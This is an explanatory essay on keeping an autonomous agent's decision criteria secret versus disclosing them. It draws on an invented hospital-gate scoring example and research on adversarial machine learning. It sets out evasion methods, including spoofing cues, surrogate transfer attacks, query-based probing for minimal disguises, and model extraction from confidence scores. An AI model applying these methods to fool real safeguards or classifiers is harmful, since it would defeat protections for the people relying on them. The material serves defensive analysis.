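# Secrecy versus disclosure of autonomous decision criteria as a defence against gaming

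## How an autonomous agent's decisions can be gamed through what it perceives

An autonomous agent is a machine that takes in information through sensors and acts on it without a person approving each act, as some artillery shells, drones and automatic gates do. Its decision criteria are the rule it uses to turn what it perceives into an action, including any weights and thresholds. Anyone who knows the criteria, or guesses them well enough, can arrange what the machine perceives so that it does what they want. One defence is to keep the criteria secret or vary them at random. Computer security experts have long distrusted such secrecy. Kerckhoffs' principle requires a system to stay secure even when attackers know everything about it except a changeable key. People who are affected by a machine's decisions, or accountable for them, have other reasons to want the criteria disclosed.

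### From value to action

An autonomous agent's decision criteria are meant to serve a value, which is whatever its deployers want it to achieve, such as getting wounded people to a surgeon quickly. No sensor measures that value, so the designer looks for cues that the agent can treat as evidence about it. A cue is a perceivable feature, such as a marking, a sound or a radio reply. The agent gives each cue it detects a weight, adds the weights together and acts only if the total passes a threshold.

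*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the SMArt 155 artillery shell selects targets. The shell scans a radius of about 150 metres with infrared and millimetre-wave sensors and checks an object's shape, material and temperature. If two of the three match, it attacks without confirmation from a human operator. It does not check whether the object belongs to the enemy, because no instrument detects that.

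Newer machines learn their cues from example pictures. Meduza (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is believed to have picked its final target using cues learned this way. Even the designer may not know which cues such a machine relies on. A 2022 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, gives the example of a model trained on photographs of ships. It could learn that destroyers are grey and container ships are black, blue or green, and would then misclassify a repainted destroyer as a container ship.

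*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019), a law review article on whether disclosure lets people cheat algorithms, explains that deciders use proxies, or cues that stand in for something else, when what they would ideally judge is impractical or impossible to know. It distinguishes three layers: recorded data stand in for a feature, features for the outcome the algorithm predicts, and that outcome for what the decider wants to know. Each layer can fail separately. A camera may miss a red cross under mud, a vehicle with a red cross may not be an ambulance, and a real ambulance may carry a bomb. Cofone and Strandburg hold that the people being judged ordinarily cannot exploit the last of these gaps, since the decider chooses what to predict. That is fair for parole boards, their main example, but an attacker can exploit this gap by stealing an ambulance.

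### The gate example

Take an invented case, simple enough to calculate with. An automatic gate at a field hospital scores each approaching vehicle:

| Cue | Points |
|---|---|
| Red cross marking | 3 |
| Siren and flashing lights | 2 |
| Valid reply from a transponder (a radio device that answers a query with a code) | 4 |

At 5 points or more the gate opens without a search. Below 5 it stays shut until guards have searched the vehicle.

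Paint and lights together score 3 + 2 = 5, which is enough to admit a lorry with a stencilled cross and a siren kit, even without a transponder. The other two pairs score 6 and 7, and no single cue scores more than 4, which is too low. The weighted rule is therefore equivalent to "any two of the three", the same form as the shell's rule, and a driver who knows this doesn't need to know the weights.

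Raising the threshold to 6 would keep out the painted lorry, but it would also make a working transponder essential. An ambulance whose transponder had failed would have to wait for a search with a patient in the back. The gate is meant to let the wounded through quickly and to keep bombs out. Nobody can say how many minutes of bleeding equal a one-in-a-thousand chance of an explosion, but any threshold sets a rate of exchange between the two, whether or not the person who set it thought of it that way.

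All three cues have close counterparts in the law of war. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996) sets out how medical units and transports should identify themselves. The emblem should be red on white and as large as circumstances call for, with the red painted over black primer so that infrared instruments can detect it. Medical vehicles should show flashing blue lights, at a recommended 60 to 100 flashes a minute. The authorities should assign each medical transport a transponder code and notify all parties to the conflict, including the enemy. These rules are deliberately public, because the emblem protects people only if the other side can recognise it. But this also means that anyone can learn how to make a vehicle look like an ambulance, whether or not the hospital publishes its score sheet. The annex also distinguishes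 the markings from the right to protection, which under Article 1 comes from the Conventions and not from the marking rules. Unless the parties agree otherwise, other vehicles may use flashing blue lights too, so a police car can lawfully score two of the five points.

### Faking the cue and changing the fact

Gaming means changing the cues an agent perceives, without changing the facts they stand for, to get a wanted decision. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, put the idea in causal terms. Write *Y* for the fact and *Ŷ* for the machine's verdict on it. Gaming changes *Ŷ* and leaves *Y* alone, whereas improvement changes both. To judge a whole rule *f*, they compare the average of *Y* after people have adapted to the rule with the average before:

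*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after adapting to *f*] − E[*Y*]

If *I*(*f*) is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, it encourages gaming. The running example is an employer who favours programmers with many open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule leads applicants to become more skilled. If skill only makes people more likely to contribute, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without improving their skill. The second case clearly applies at the gate, because painting a cross on a lorry doesn't change whether it carries wounded people or explosives.

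Miller and colleagues add that a rule based only on non-causal cues can still encourage improvement if changing the underlying fact together with the cue is easier than faking the cue alone. The gate would meet this condition if running a real ambulance cost less than buying a tin of paint. Cofone and Strandburg reach a similar point through signalling theory, the branch of game theory about what one party can credibly convey to another. A signal is informative when it is much easier to send for those who have the quality in question than for those who lack it. Paint is uninformative because it costs everyone the same.

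Some recent work separates the two kinds of change less sharply. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that the statistical relation between features and qualification still holds after people alter their features, so the same change can be partly manipulation and partly improvement. That assumption may suit a loan applicant who starts paying debts on time, but it doesn't suit the gate, where the relation between red crosses and ambulances weakens as soon as bombers start painting crosses.

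Gaming by an adversary is usually called spoofing. It can either imitate a cue, as the painted lorry does, or suppress one. People in Zaporizhzhia now hang slanted plastic sheeting over gas tanks so that the drones' software will not recognise the shape, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, an August 2026 report by the Slovenian outlet 24ur. Imitation is generally harder, because it has to produce one particular wrong answer, while suppression succeeds with any wrong answer. Suppression doesn't help a driver who wants to get through the gate, since no cue lowers the score, but it might greatly help an enemy who wants to hurt the hospital. An ambulance whose transponder is jammed still has 5 points and the gate opens, but if the enemy also throws mud over its cross, its score falls to 2 and it has to wait.

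### Who is doing it, and what they know

The gas tanks show that gaming is not always wicked. Miller and colleagues point out that the word tends to carry a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever operates the system. It helps to distinguish three people at the gate. An enemy paints a cross on a lorry full of explosives. A supplier carrying tinned food does the same because the search queue is long. A villager with an injured neighbour in the back of a pickup paints a cross on a bedsheet and sounds the horn.

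The villager has no authority to display the emblem, but the fact the hospital cares about is true, so letting the pickup in is the right decision. Cofone and Strandburg would call this error correction, in which a person works around a poor proxy and gets the result a better one would have given. Hinck and colleagues report a similar range in recorded uses of the real emblem, from civilian bodies using it in good faith outside its proper context to combatants using it to disguise military targets. The three crosses may look identical to a camera, but they differ in how much harm results from opening the gate or keeping it shut.

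The three also differ in what they can find out about the gate. The useful distinctions come from research on attacks against machine learning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) has catalogued.

An adversary with full access has the decision rule itself, which is the score sheet or, in a learned system, the model and its internal parameters. NIST calls an attack with this level of access a white-box attack. At the gate, the adversary can read the score sheet and choose the easiest combination that reaches 5. NIST regards full knowledge as a very strong assumption, and researchers study it mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case.

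An adversary limited to probing cannot read the rule but can present inputs and observe the results. Sometimes the machine also returns a confidence score, which helps a lot. Suppose a gate checks three cues, each present or absent, and shows only whether it opens. There are eight combinations, so an adversary could learn the rule in at most eight visits. Image classifiers have vastly more possible inputs, but NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool them.

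The third kind of adversary has only a surrogate, a model built or obtained to stand in for the one it cannot inspect. A bomber who is afraid to approach the gate might study photographs of ambulances, read the treaty annex, build a plausible scoring rule and work against that. The *Proceedings* article expects navies to be in this position, relying on "best-guess models" because they can see neither an opponent's recognition software nor its outputs. Such guesses can succeed because models trained separately for the same task often draw their boundaries in similar places, so an input that fools one tends to fool another. The levels overlap in practice, since some attackers train their surrogate on answers obtained by probing the real system and so know more than an adversary with only a surrogate.

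Real attackers often need only much simpler methods than these. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (fraudulent copies of genuine websites) that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of computing optimal changes. US federal prosecutors described a man who got past a face recognition service with fake driving licences and wigs.

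### Secrecy, randomness, complexity and authentication

Keeping an agent's decision criteria secret would leave an adversary to probe the agent or use a surrogate model instead of working from full access. Secrecy changes only who knows the criteria, not how the agent applies them. Three other measures are often called secrecy too.

Randomness makes the rule itself vary. If the hospital drew one of several score sheets by lot each morning, it could post the whole set on the fence and a driver would still not know which sheet was in force that day. Organisations often combine this variation with secrecy, which makes it hard to tell which of the two is working. Credit card companies, as Cofone and Strandburg note, both conceal their fraud detection methods and keep changing them.

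A public, fixed rule can also be hard to exploit because it is complicated. Cofone and Strandburg rely partly on this point. An algorithm that combines hundreds of features in non-linear ways may force a cheat to change so many of them together that the effort outweighs the gain. This argument fits a person changing their own life to improve a credit score, but it fits an enemy with a computer much less well. Software can search for the right combination automatically, and a complicated learned rule may contain unintended shortcuts, like the grey hulls.

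Authentication keeps the rule the same but changes the cue so that only someone holding a key (a short secret that is hard to guess and easy to replace) can produce the cue. How far the gate can rely on a valid transponder reply, which earns 4 points, depends on whether the reply is authenticated. A fixed code that every party to the war has been told, as in the treaty annex, is only an identifier, because anyone with a suitable radio can repeat it. A new reply computed from a key for each query is far harder to fake. For a digital version of the protective emblem, Hinck and colleagues propose certificates like those web browsers check, signed by a trusted body that can also revoke them. Anyone can still read the message, which matters for hospital ships because they have to communicate without encryption.

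Work on such an emblem is under way. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants one to mark hospitals' computer systems, as its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a July draft for an internet standards working group, was still setting out requirements. Even a perfect certificate would show only who vouched for a vehicle, so a captured ambulance with its equipment intact would pass.

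None of these three measures requires the hospital to hide its score sheet. If it hid the sheet anyway, which adversaries would that hinder, for how long, and how much would it harm the people who come to the gate in good faith?

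## The argument for hiding the criteria

The case for secrecy rests on three premises: a gamer needs to know the criteria, at least roughly; hiding the criteria denies the gamer that knowledge; and the resulting gain in robustness outweighs the drawbacks of hiding them. If all three hold for a particular machine, its deployers have good reason not to disclose how it decides.

Governments and companies often argue this way, and Cofone and Strandburg collected examples. The US tax authority hides the formula it uses to select returns for audit and the score it gives each taxpayer. The head of the FBI's tracking technology unit said in an affidavit that discussing the bureau's phone-tracking equipment in court could help suspects develop countermeasures. When a consumer group tried to get the scoring models of four insurers, the insurers won by arguing that the models were trade secrets and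 that confidentiality served the public interest. People who argue for secrecy this way rarely set out its benefits and drawbacks in any detail.

Automation makes the worry about gaming more serious. An interviewer may notice that candidates have started wearing suits only to make an impression, and may stop giving weight to suits. An algorithm that nobody modifies always returns the same result for the same input. It may also replace many human decision-makers, so one successful trick works on all the decisions they used to make separately.

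### What a gamer needs

Cofone and Strandburg accept the first premise: to game an algorithm effectively, people need to know which cues it uses and something about how it combines them. But they reject the blanket claim that disclosure will lead to gaming. They argue that a disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions hold together:

- The cues are weak, meaning that they have only a loose connection with what the decider ideally wants to know.
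- The disclosure concerns cues that people can change.
- Changing them, singly and in combination, costs less than the better decision is worth.
- The change improves the score without improving the underlying fact.

Many disclosures fail at least one of these conditions. Suppose an employer's algorithm prefers tall applicants for a job stacking shelves. A short applicant who learns this can't make herself taller, but she can point out that short people may be better at stocking the lower shelves. The cost condition is less clear. A drug courier who learns that last-minute cash tickets attract attention could book two weeks ahead by credit card, but would then leave a data trail and might have to reorganise the business around advance bookings.

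The painted cross at the hospital gate meets all four conditions, but a transponder reply computed from a key does not, because a driver without the key has no practical way to produce one. The hospital could therefore announce that such a reply earns 4 points without helping anyone cheat.

Some of Cofone and Strandburg's optimism does not apply to autonomous agents. They expect people to falsify input data only rarely, because a decider can get the data from someone else. An employer who doubts an applicant's grades, for example, can ask the university. But a camera at a gate gets all its data from the vehicle, which the driver may have prepared, and no third party can supply that data instead.

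The cost condition deserves a closer look, because it is where secrecy has its effect. Cofone and Strandburg note that a gamer who is unsure whether a trick will work must discount the reward by the chance of success. Failure may also bring losses of its own. Let *V* be the reward, *c* the cost of trying, *L* the further loss if the attempt fails, and *p* the chance that it succeeds. Trying is worthwhile if

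*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* > 0, or equivalently *p* > (*c* + *L*)/(*V* + *L*).

Secrecy works by lowering *p*, the chance that the trick succeeds. Suppose that paint and a siren kit cost 20 units and that getting through the gate unsearched is worth 100, both to the supplier with the tinned food and to the bomber. If the trick fails, the supplier goes back to the queue and loses nothing more, so he needs only a chance above 20/100, or 20%. The bomber would also lose a lorry, the explosives and a driver, together worth 300, and so needs a chance above (20 + 300)/(100 + 300), or 80%.

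Suppose the hospital publishes the points for each cue but not the threshold. Neither driver has a working transponder, so each can earn at most 5 points from paint and lights. If the drivers regard every whole number from 1 to 9 as an equally likely threshold, they put their chance of success at 5 in 9, or about 56%. The supplier comes but the bomber stays away. Once the hospital publishes the threshold, the chance rises to 100% and both come.

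The figures are invented, but they show why a small secret can matter a lot to someone who would lose a great deal by failing and very little to someone who can try again. The effect also depends heavily on what the attacker guesses. A bomber might reason that the hospital can't turn away every ambulance with a broken transponder, so it must accept paint and lights. If that raises the bomber's estimate from 56% to 85%, the hidden threshold no longer deters anyone.

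### Which parts of the criteria matter

The parts of the score sheet differ in how much they would help a gamer.

| What the hospital discloses | What a gamer learns |
|---|---|
| List of cues | Very little, since the treaty annex already describes them |
| Weights only | Which cues count most, but not how many are enough |
| Threshold only | That 5 points are enough, but not how to earn them |
| Weights and threshold | The cheapest combination that opens the gate |

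Cofone and Strandburg recommend partial disclosure for this reason. Banks and credit bureaus already tell people which features they consider without giving the exact weights, which leaves a cheat unsure what to change. This protection is weaker at the gate because no cue lowers the score, so a gamer who can fake all three cues needs neither the weights nor the threshold. Hiding them inconveniences only gamers who lack the means to fake all three.

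Some cues are so obvious that disclosing them gives nothing away, since any driver would guess that a red cross helps. But disclosing an unexpected cue could help an enemy. If a ship classifier had learned to associate grey hulls with destroyers, for example, an enemy who found out could exploit this simply by repainting a ship. The most valuable secrets may therefore be the most embarrassing ones, because they show that the machine relies on something it shouldn't. Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision-makers who rely on weak cues have a motive to hide them, and can use the risk of gaming, which is often real in such cases, as an excuse.

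A learned system has no written criteria to publish or hide. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) divides what an attacker may know about such a system into its training data, features, learning algorithm, and trained parameters. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) varied this knowledge when they attacked five programs that detect faked images of faces. Averaged over three attacks, the success rate was 85.7% when they computed the attacks on the target model itself and 68.7% when they used a model with a different architecture trained on the same data. Hiding both the architecture and the parameters thus reduced average success by 17 percentage points, but it reduced the strongest attack's success by only about 10, from 99.6% to 89.8%.

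The training data may be more important to hide than the architecture. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), attackers who knew the data but not the architecture did almost as well at shifting a model's average prediction as attackers who knew everything. Alecci, Conti and Marchiori (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, also found that attacks were weaker when the surrogate's training data came from a different source. But Richards and Forsythe (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied how much data the attacker and the defender shared, and attack success did not rise with the overlap as expected. A defender therefore can't be confident how much protection hiding the training data provides. It may provide little for a camera that recognises ambulances, since an enemy can collect its own photographs of them.

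### What hiding can deny

The second premise is that hiding the criteria keeps a gamer from knowing them. The treaty annex is public, so the hospital can hide only the weights and the threshold. Even these affect whether the gate opens, which anyone can watch. An enemy also doesn't need to know all the criteria, only whether paint and lights are enough to open the gate. It could find out through the simplest form of probing, by sending one empty lorry with the right paint and lights to the gate once.

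Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, offers a way to judge how long a secret of this kind will last. His example is a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first intruder on the path. An intruder who notices it will step around it from then on, and may tell others where it is. Hiding a defence therefore works best when attackers are new, learn little from each attempt and do not share what they learn. It works badly against easily repeated attacks by people who communicate, which is the usual situation in computer security. Swire describes a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze for good. A hacker with only one copy will probably fail, but one with many copies can ruin eleven and still get in with the twelfth.

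A later version of the model outlined in the Berkman Klein Center's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* also considers how unique a defence is. If fifty hospitals use the same score sheet, a driver who works it out at one gate can use that knowledge at all the others.

Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera. An intruder can walk past the camera many times without noticing it, so it stays useful much longer than the pit. The gate resembles the pit, because every driver sees the verdict at once. The hospital could make the gate more like the camera by letting every vehicle through and silently alerting guards further in when one scored badly. Drivers would then learn nothing from getting through, but any bomb would also be closer to the wards.

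### Measuring the gain from one secret

The third premise compares a gain with a loss, so assessing it requires numbers. The most direct attempt to measure the gain is *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026), presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The researchers asked what an attacker gains from learning only whether an image classifier has been defended against adversarial examples. These are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a model misclassify them. One defence is to include such images in the classifier's training.

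The attacker never sees the target or queries it beforehand. Instead, the attacker computes the altered image on a surrogate and submits it to the target once, hoping it works there too. Fenaux and colleagues tested nine published attacks of this type using 181 models (92 undefended and 89 defended). They used two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger images in a thousand categories). The attacker must choose between a defended and an undefended surrogate, and knowing about the target helps with that choice.

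Averaged over the nine attacks, Fenaux and colleagues found these error rates, in per cent:

| Target model | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.3 |

Attackers do better on average when the surrogate matches the target. The percentages count every wrong answer, including mistakes the models make without any attack, so the attacks account for only part of each figure.

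Fenaux and colleagues measured the harm of disclosure to the defender as the difference in the attacker's success rate between two games. In the first, the defender discloses nothing and both sides choose at the same time. The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the second, a Stackelberg game, the defender announces a choice and the attacker responds to it.

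An attack called VNI-FGSM shows how the cost arises. On ImageNet its success rates are:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always uses a defended model, the attacker chooses a defended surrogate and succeeds 36.41% of the time. A silent defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model. Let *q* be the share of the time it does so. The attacker's two options are equally good when

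58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* ≈ 0.215. The attacker then succeeds 36.07% of the time with either surrogate. In the disclosure game the defender has to commit to one type of model, and the best it can do is announce a defended one, which brings the figure back to 36.41%. Disclosure therefore costs 0.34 percentage points. The loss comes from giving up the random mixture, so a defender who published the odds but kept each draw secret would avoid it.

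Nine attacks on two datasets give 18 such comparisons. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of them, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven. These figures assume the attacker can use only one attack. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose the best of the nine, disclosure gave the attacker no advantage on CIFAR-10 and an advantage of 0.18 points on ImageNet.

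Defending the model has a far larger effect than concealing the defence. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM succeeded 85.55% of the time against undefended models and 29.47% against defended ones, with a matching surrogate in each case. That 56-point drop is more than fifty times the largest loss from disclosure in the study. Announcing the defence did not raise the 29.47% rate, because on CIFAR-10 a defended model was the defender's better choice whichever surrogate the attacker used. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that concealing a defence can benefit the defender, and their results support this, but anyone with a limited budget should spend it on the defence before trying to conceal it.

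One result in the study is more favourable to secrecy. The equilibrium figures assume an attacker who chooses strategically. Earlier tests of these attacks used only undefended surrogates, and an attacker who did the same would reach at most 16.89% against defended CIFAR-10 models, compared with 29.47% for one who chose freely. Keeping the defence secret could therefore lower that attacker's result by up to 12.58 points. The advantage would last until the attacker tried a defended surrogate, which Fenaux and colleagues have now publicly shown to work better.

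Fenaux and colleagues measure the value of one bit of information, whether a model is defended. The attacker never learns the type of defence, the architecture or the parameters, so the results don't show how much full disclosure would help an attacker. Serrano and colleagues found a 17-point average difference from hiding a model's architecture and parameters, which suggests that larger secrets can be considerably more valuable, although that figure comes from undefended models. Fenaux and colleagues also count any wrong answer as a success, so their test is closer to making a system miss an ambulance than to making it mistake another vehicle for one.

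Their attacker also can't choose not to attack. In practice, announcing a defence might deter some attackers. A bomber who needs an 80% chance of success would attack if they believed the chance was 85.55%, but would give up on learning that it was 29.47%. For deployers facing cautious enemies, disclosing that a defence exists could be safer than hiding it.

### Where secrecy is strongest

The argument for secrecy is strongest when an enemy meets the machine only a few times, each failed attempt uses up a lot of the enemy's resources, and the secret has to last only a short while. Swire's example is a power grid or air defence system with several control centres, which an attacker has to knock out in the right combination. Probing one part doesn't show how the whole will respond, and the attacker can't rehearse the full attack.

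Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, make a similar argument about learned systems. They imagine someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system with a disguise tested on a surrogate. They think this traveller would refuse an 80% chance of success because it leaves a one-in-five chance of detection. Such an attacker cares whether one particular disguise will work on one particular system.

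Katzir and Elovici tested whether an attacker could predict which altered images would fool a hidden model. They trained a surrogate and 100 target models with the same design on the same pictures of handwritten digits, varying only the random numbers from which training started. They then made 100,000 altered images that fooled the surrogate. On average, an image fooled only 8% of the targets, or 36% in a second experiment on CIFAR-10. They also compared two surrogates that differed only in their starting numbers. Leaving out altered images that fooled no target, the outcomes agreed only 27% of the time. Keeping the parameters secret therefore made testing on a surrogate unreliable, even for an attacker who knew everything else.

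Katzir and Elovici overstate their case when they conclude that attackers who can't risk failing have little use for surrogates. Their method produced images that had only just crossed the surrogate's boundary between two answers, and such images are probably among the least likely to fool another model. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, an attack designed to work across models succeeded 98.43% of the time against undefended CIFAR-10 models whose parameters it did not use. Even a very cautious attacker might accept those odds. No attack reached 30% against defended models on CIFAR-10, so uncertainty makes more sense as a deterrent when the model also has a real defence.

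"A few encounters" also has to mean very few. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, found that an attacker who picks a surrogate at random may do far worse than one who probes the target directly, but that a few preliminary queries were enough to pick a good surrogate. Encounters have to be counted across all machines with the same criteria. An artillery shell makes only one decision, but an enemy may see hundreds of shells of the same type.

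Secrecy that eventually fails can still be useful if it lasts long enough. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of software flaws, found that full public disclosure made attacks begin sooner and spread faster, but didn't change their total volume. Keeping the flaws quiet seems to have delayed attacks without preventing them. For a drone on a two-hour flight, a delay may be enough. A field hospital that moves every three weeks can write a new score sheet each time, but if it stays in one place all winter with the same sheet, the enemy has months to send empty lorries.

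## Working out hidden criteria by testing the agent

An enemy who sends empty lorries to the gate learns something about its criteria from each one, because the gate can't apply them without showing the result. If two lorries are alike except that one has a siren, and the gate opens only for that one, the enemy learns that a siren counts in a lorry's favour. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), the first formal study of this problem, calls such a pair a sign witness because it shows whether a cue raises or lowers the score.

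Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, point out that probes arrive by the same route as ordinary inputs. An operator therefore can't close that route to probes without also closing it to ordinary users. They give the example of a website that tells people from programs by mouse speed and click time. Someone who guesses that click time matters can try a range of human reaction times and note which ones pass.

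### Ten trials instead of 1,024

Suppose the hospital replaces its three cues with ten, all of which an enemy can fake, and hides the weights and the threshold. Each cue is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The enemy can skip testing nearly all of them if adding a cue never lowers the score and a vehicle with all ten faked cues gets in.

The enemy removes one cue from that vehicle and sends the vehicle to the gate again. If the gate stays shut, the enemy puts the cue back before testing the next one; otherwise the cue stays off. After ten trials the enemy has tested every cue, and those left form a minimal disguise, from which nothing more can be removed. No cue needs a second test, because a cue that was necessary when the vehicle had more of the others is still necessary when it has fewer.

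A tester needs three trials to find a minimal set of cues that opens the original gate. A real ambulance with all three cues scores 9. Without the transponder it scores 5 and still gets in, so the tester leaves the transponder off. Removing the cross as well lowers the score to 2, and removing the lights instead lowers it to 3. Both scores are too low to get in, so the tester keeps the cross and the lights. Removing the cross first would have left the lights and transponder, which is no use to someone who can't fake the transponder's reply. A sensible tester therefore first tries removing the cue that is hardest to fake.

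A disguise can be minimal, meaning that no cue can be removed without it failing, and still not be the smallest possible. Suppose a disguise needs 8 points to work, and two of the ten available cues are worth 4 points each while the other eight are worth 2. A tester who starts with all ten and happens to remove the two large cues first will end up with four small ones. Lowd and Meek's method also tries replacing any two cues with one that is missing, which here would lead to the best disguise, the two large cues, in at most 80 trials. They proved that if every change counts equally, the method never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. If a disguise less than half the size existed, its most helpful cue would be worth more than the two least helpful cues in the larger one, so the method would have found a swap.

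Thresholds on measured quantities fall even faster. Suppose the camera accepts a cross only above some width, which could be any of 1,000 whole numbers of millimetres. Testing the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, so ten yes-or-no answers are enough. In general the number of trials is

*L* = ⌈log₂(*G*/*η*)⌉,

where *G* is the width of the initial range, *η* is the accuracy wanted and the brackets mean rounding up. A million possible widths would take only 20 trials. This works when more of the cue is always better. A gate might reject lights that flash either too slowly or too fast, and then the tester needs one rate that works and a separate search for each limit.

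An agent that reports a score with its decision reveals much more about its criteria. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) describes how Tramèr and colleagues copied models from commercial prediction services. Logistic regression, a common type of model, turns *d* features into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *β*)), where *x* is the input, *w* holds the weights and *β* is a constant. Each reported confidence gives one linear equation in the weights and the constant, so *d* + 1 suitable queries recover them all, which means eleven queries for ten cues. Without the confidence values, Tramèr and colleagues could still make copies that agreed with their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Hiding the score is therefore worthwhile, and at a gate it has almost no effect on honest drivers.

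### Evading a rule without learning it

A tester with a minimal disguise knows one combination that works and may know little about most of the others, but one is enough to get in. Lowd and Meek's definition of the problem reflects this. Their attacker starts with one accepted and one rejected input, assigns a penalty to each change, and tries to find an accepted input whose total penalty is the lowest possible or within a fixed multiple of it. The number of queries must grow only polynomially with the number of features, for example with its square, rather than doubling with each new feature.

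For rules that add up weighted continuous measurements, Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can get as close as desired to the least effort needed to get past the rule. Cues that are either present or absent are harder to handle, because even deciding whether a particular cue ever affects the outcome is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. The swapping method still works because it doesn't depend on the answer.

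They tested the swapping method on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could add or disguise words and see which messages got through. In at least half of the successful runs, the disguise needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and it never needed more than 50% extra. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words. In 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the spammer never found a first sign witness, so the attack couldn't start. A spammer can easily send thousands of messages to a test account, but nobody could run that many tests if each one meant sending a lorry to a hospital.

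Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to rules for which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex region. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Such rules include weighted sums and alarms that accept anything within a certain distance of normal.

When the region a rule rejects is convex, an attacker can find a disguise close to the cheapest without learning the whole boundary. Suppose the rule uses ten measurements, the cheapest disguise that gets past it costs between 1 and 1,000 units, and the attacker will accept a cost within 10% of the cheapest. In each round, the attacker tries up to 20 disguises of equal cost, each moving one measurement up or down. If the rule rejects all 20, convexity guarantees that it also rejects everything cheaper.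 If it accepts one, that disguise's cost becomes the new upper limit. The search takes log₂(log₂ 1,000/log₂ 1.1) ≈ 6.2 rounds, rounded up to 7, so 140 trials are enough. Learning the whole boundary of a general convex region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

Nelson and colleagues proved that in the worst case any method needs at least as many queries as there are measurements. Adding measurements therefore slows an attacker, but only in proportion to the number added. Their efficient method also assumes that the size of a disguise is the sum of its separate changes. If size is instead the straight-line distance from the original input, finding a disguise close to the smallest possible can take exponentially many queries.

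Later experiments did not require the disguise to take little effort. In *'Security Theater'*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) simulated attackers who knew which features a classifier used but not its type or training data. Across ten datasets, the attackers evaded detection more than 95% of the time on average, although the classifiers appeared to be over 90% accurate. In one of the two attacks, the attackers collected accepted inputs and generated new ones near them.

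### How many queries a perception model takes

Cameras are harder to probe than a gate with ten cues because a colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 separate values. Most queries also reveal little, since a label typically changes only when an input moves across or near the boundary between two answers (*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, 2025). Attacks that use only labels often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, 2026).

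Researchers are trying to reduce the number of queries needed, partly by using surrogate models to decide where to search. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) warns that a poor starting direction is difficult to correct with fewer than 100 queries. But these attacks use many of their queries to make the alteration small, which someone painting a lorry to fool the agent doesn't need to do unless a guard is watching.

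Copying the model exactly is much harder than evading it. Cryptographers have studied the problem since 2020, because recovering a network's parameters from its outputs resembles recovering a secret key. At first they assumed that the attacker could see the network's raw scores. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues published a method that needs only labels, and they believed it ran in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that it does not always do so, because some neurons stay active for almost every input and the number of queries needed to see one switch off grows exponentially with the network's depth. They proposed working out the missing weights from the next layer instead.

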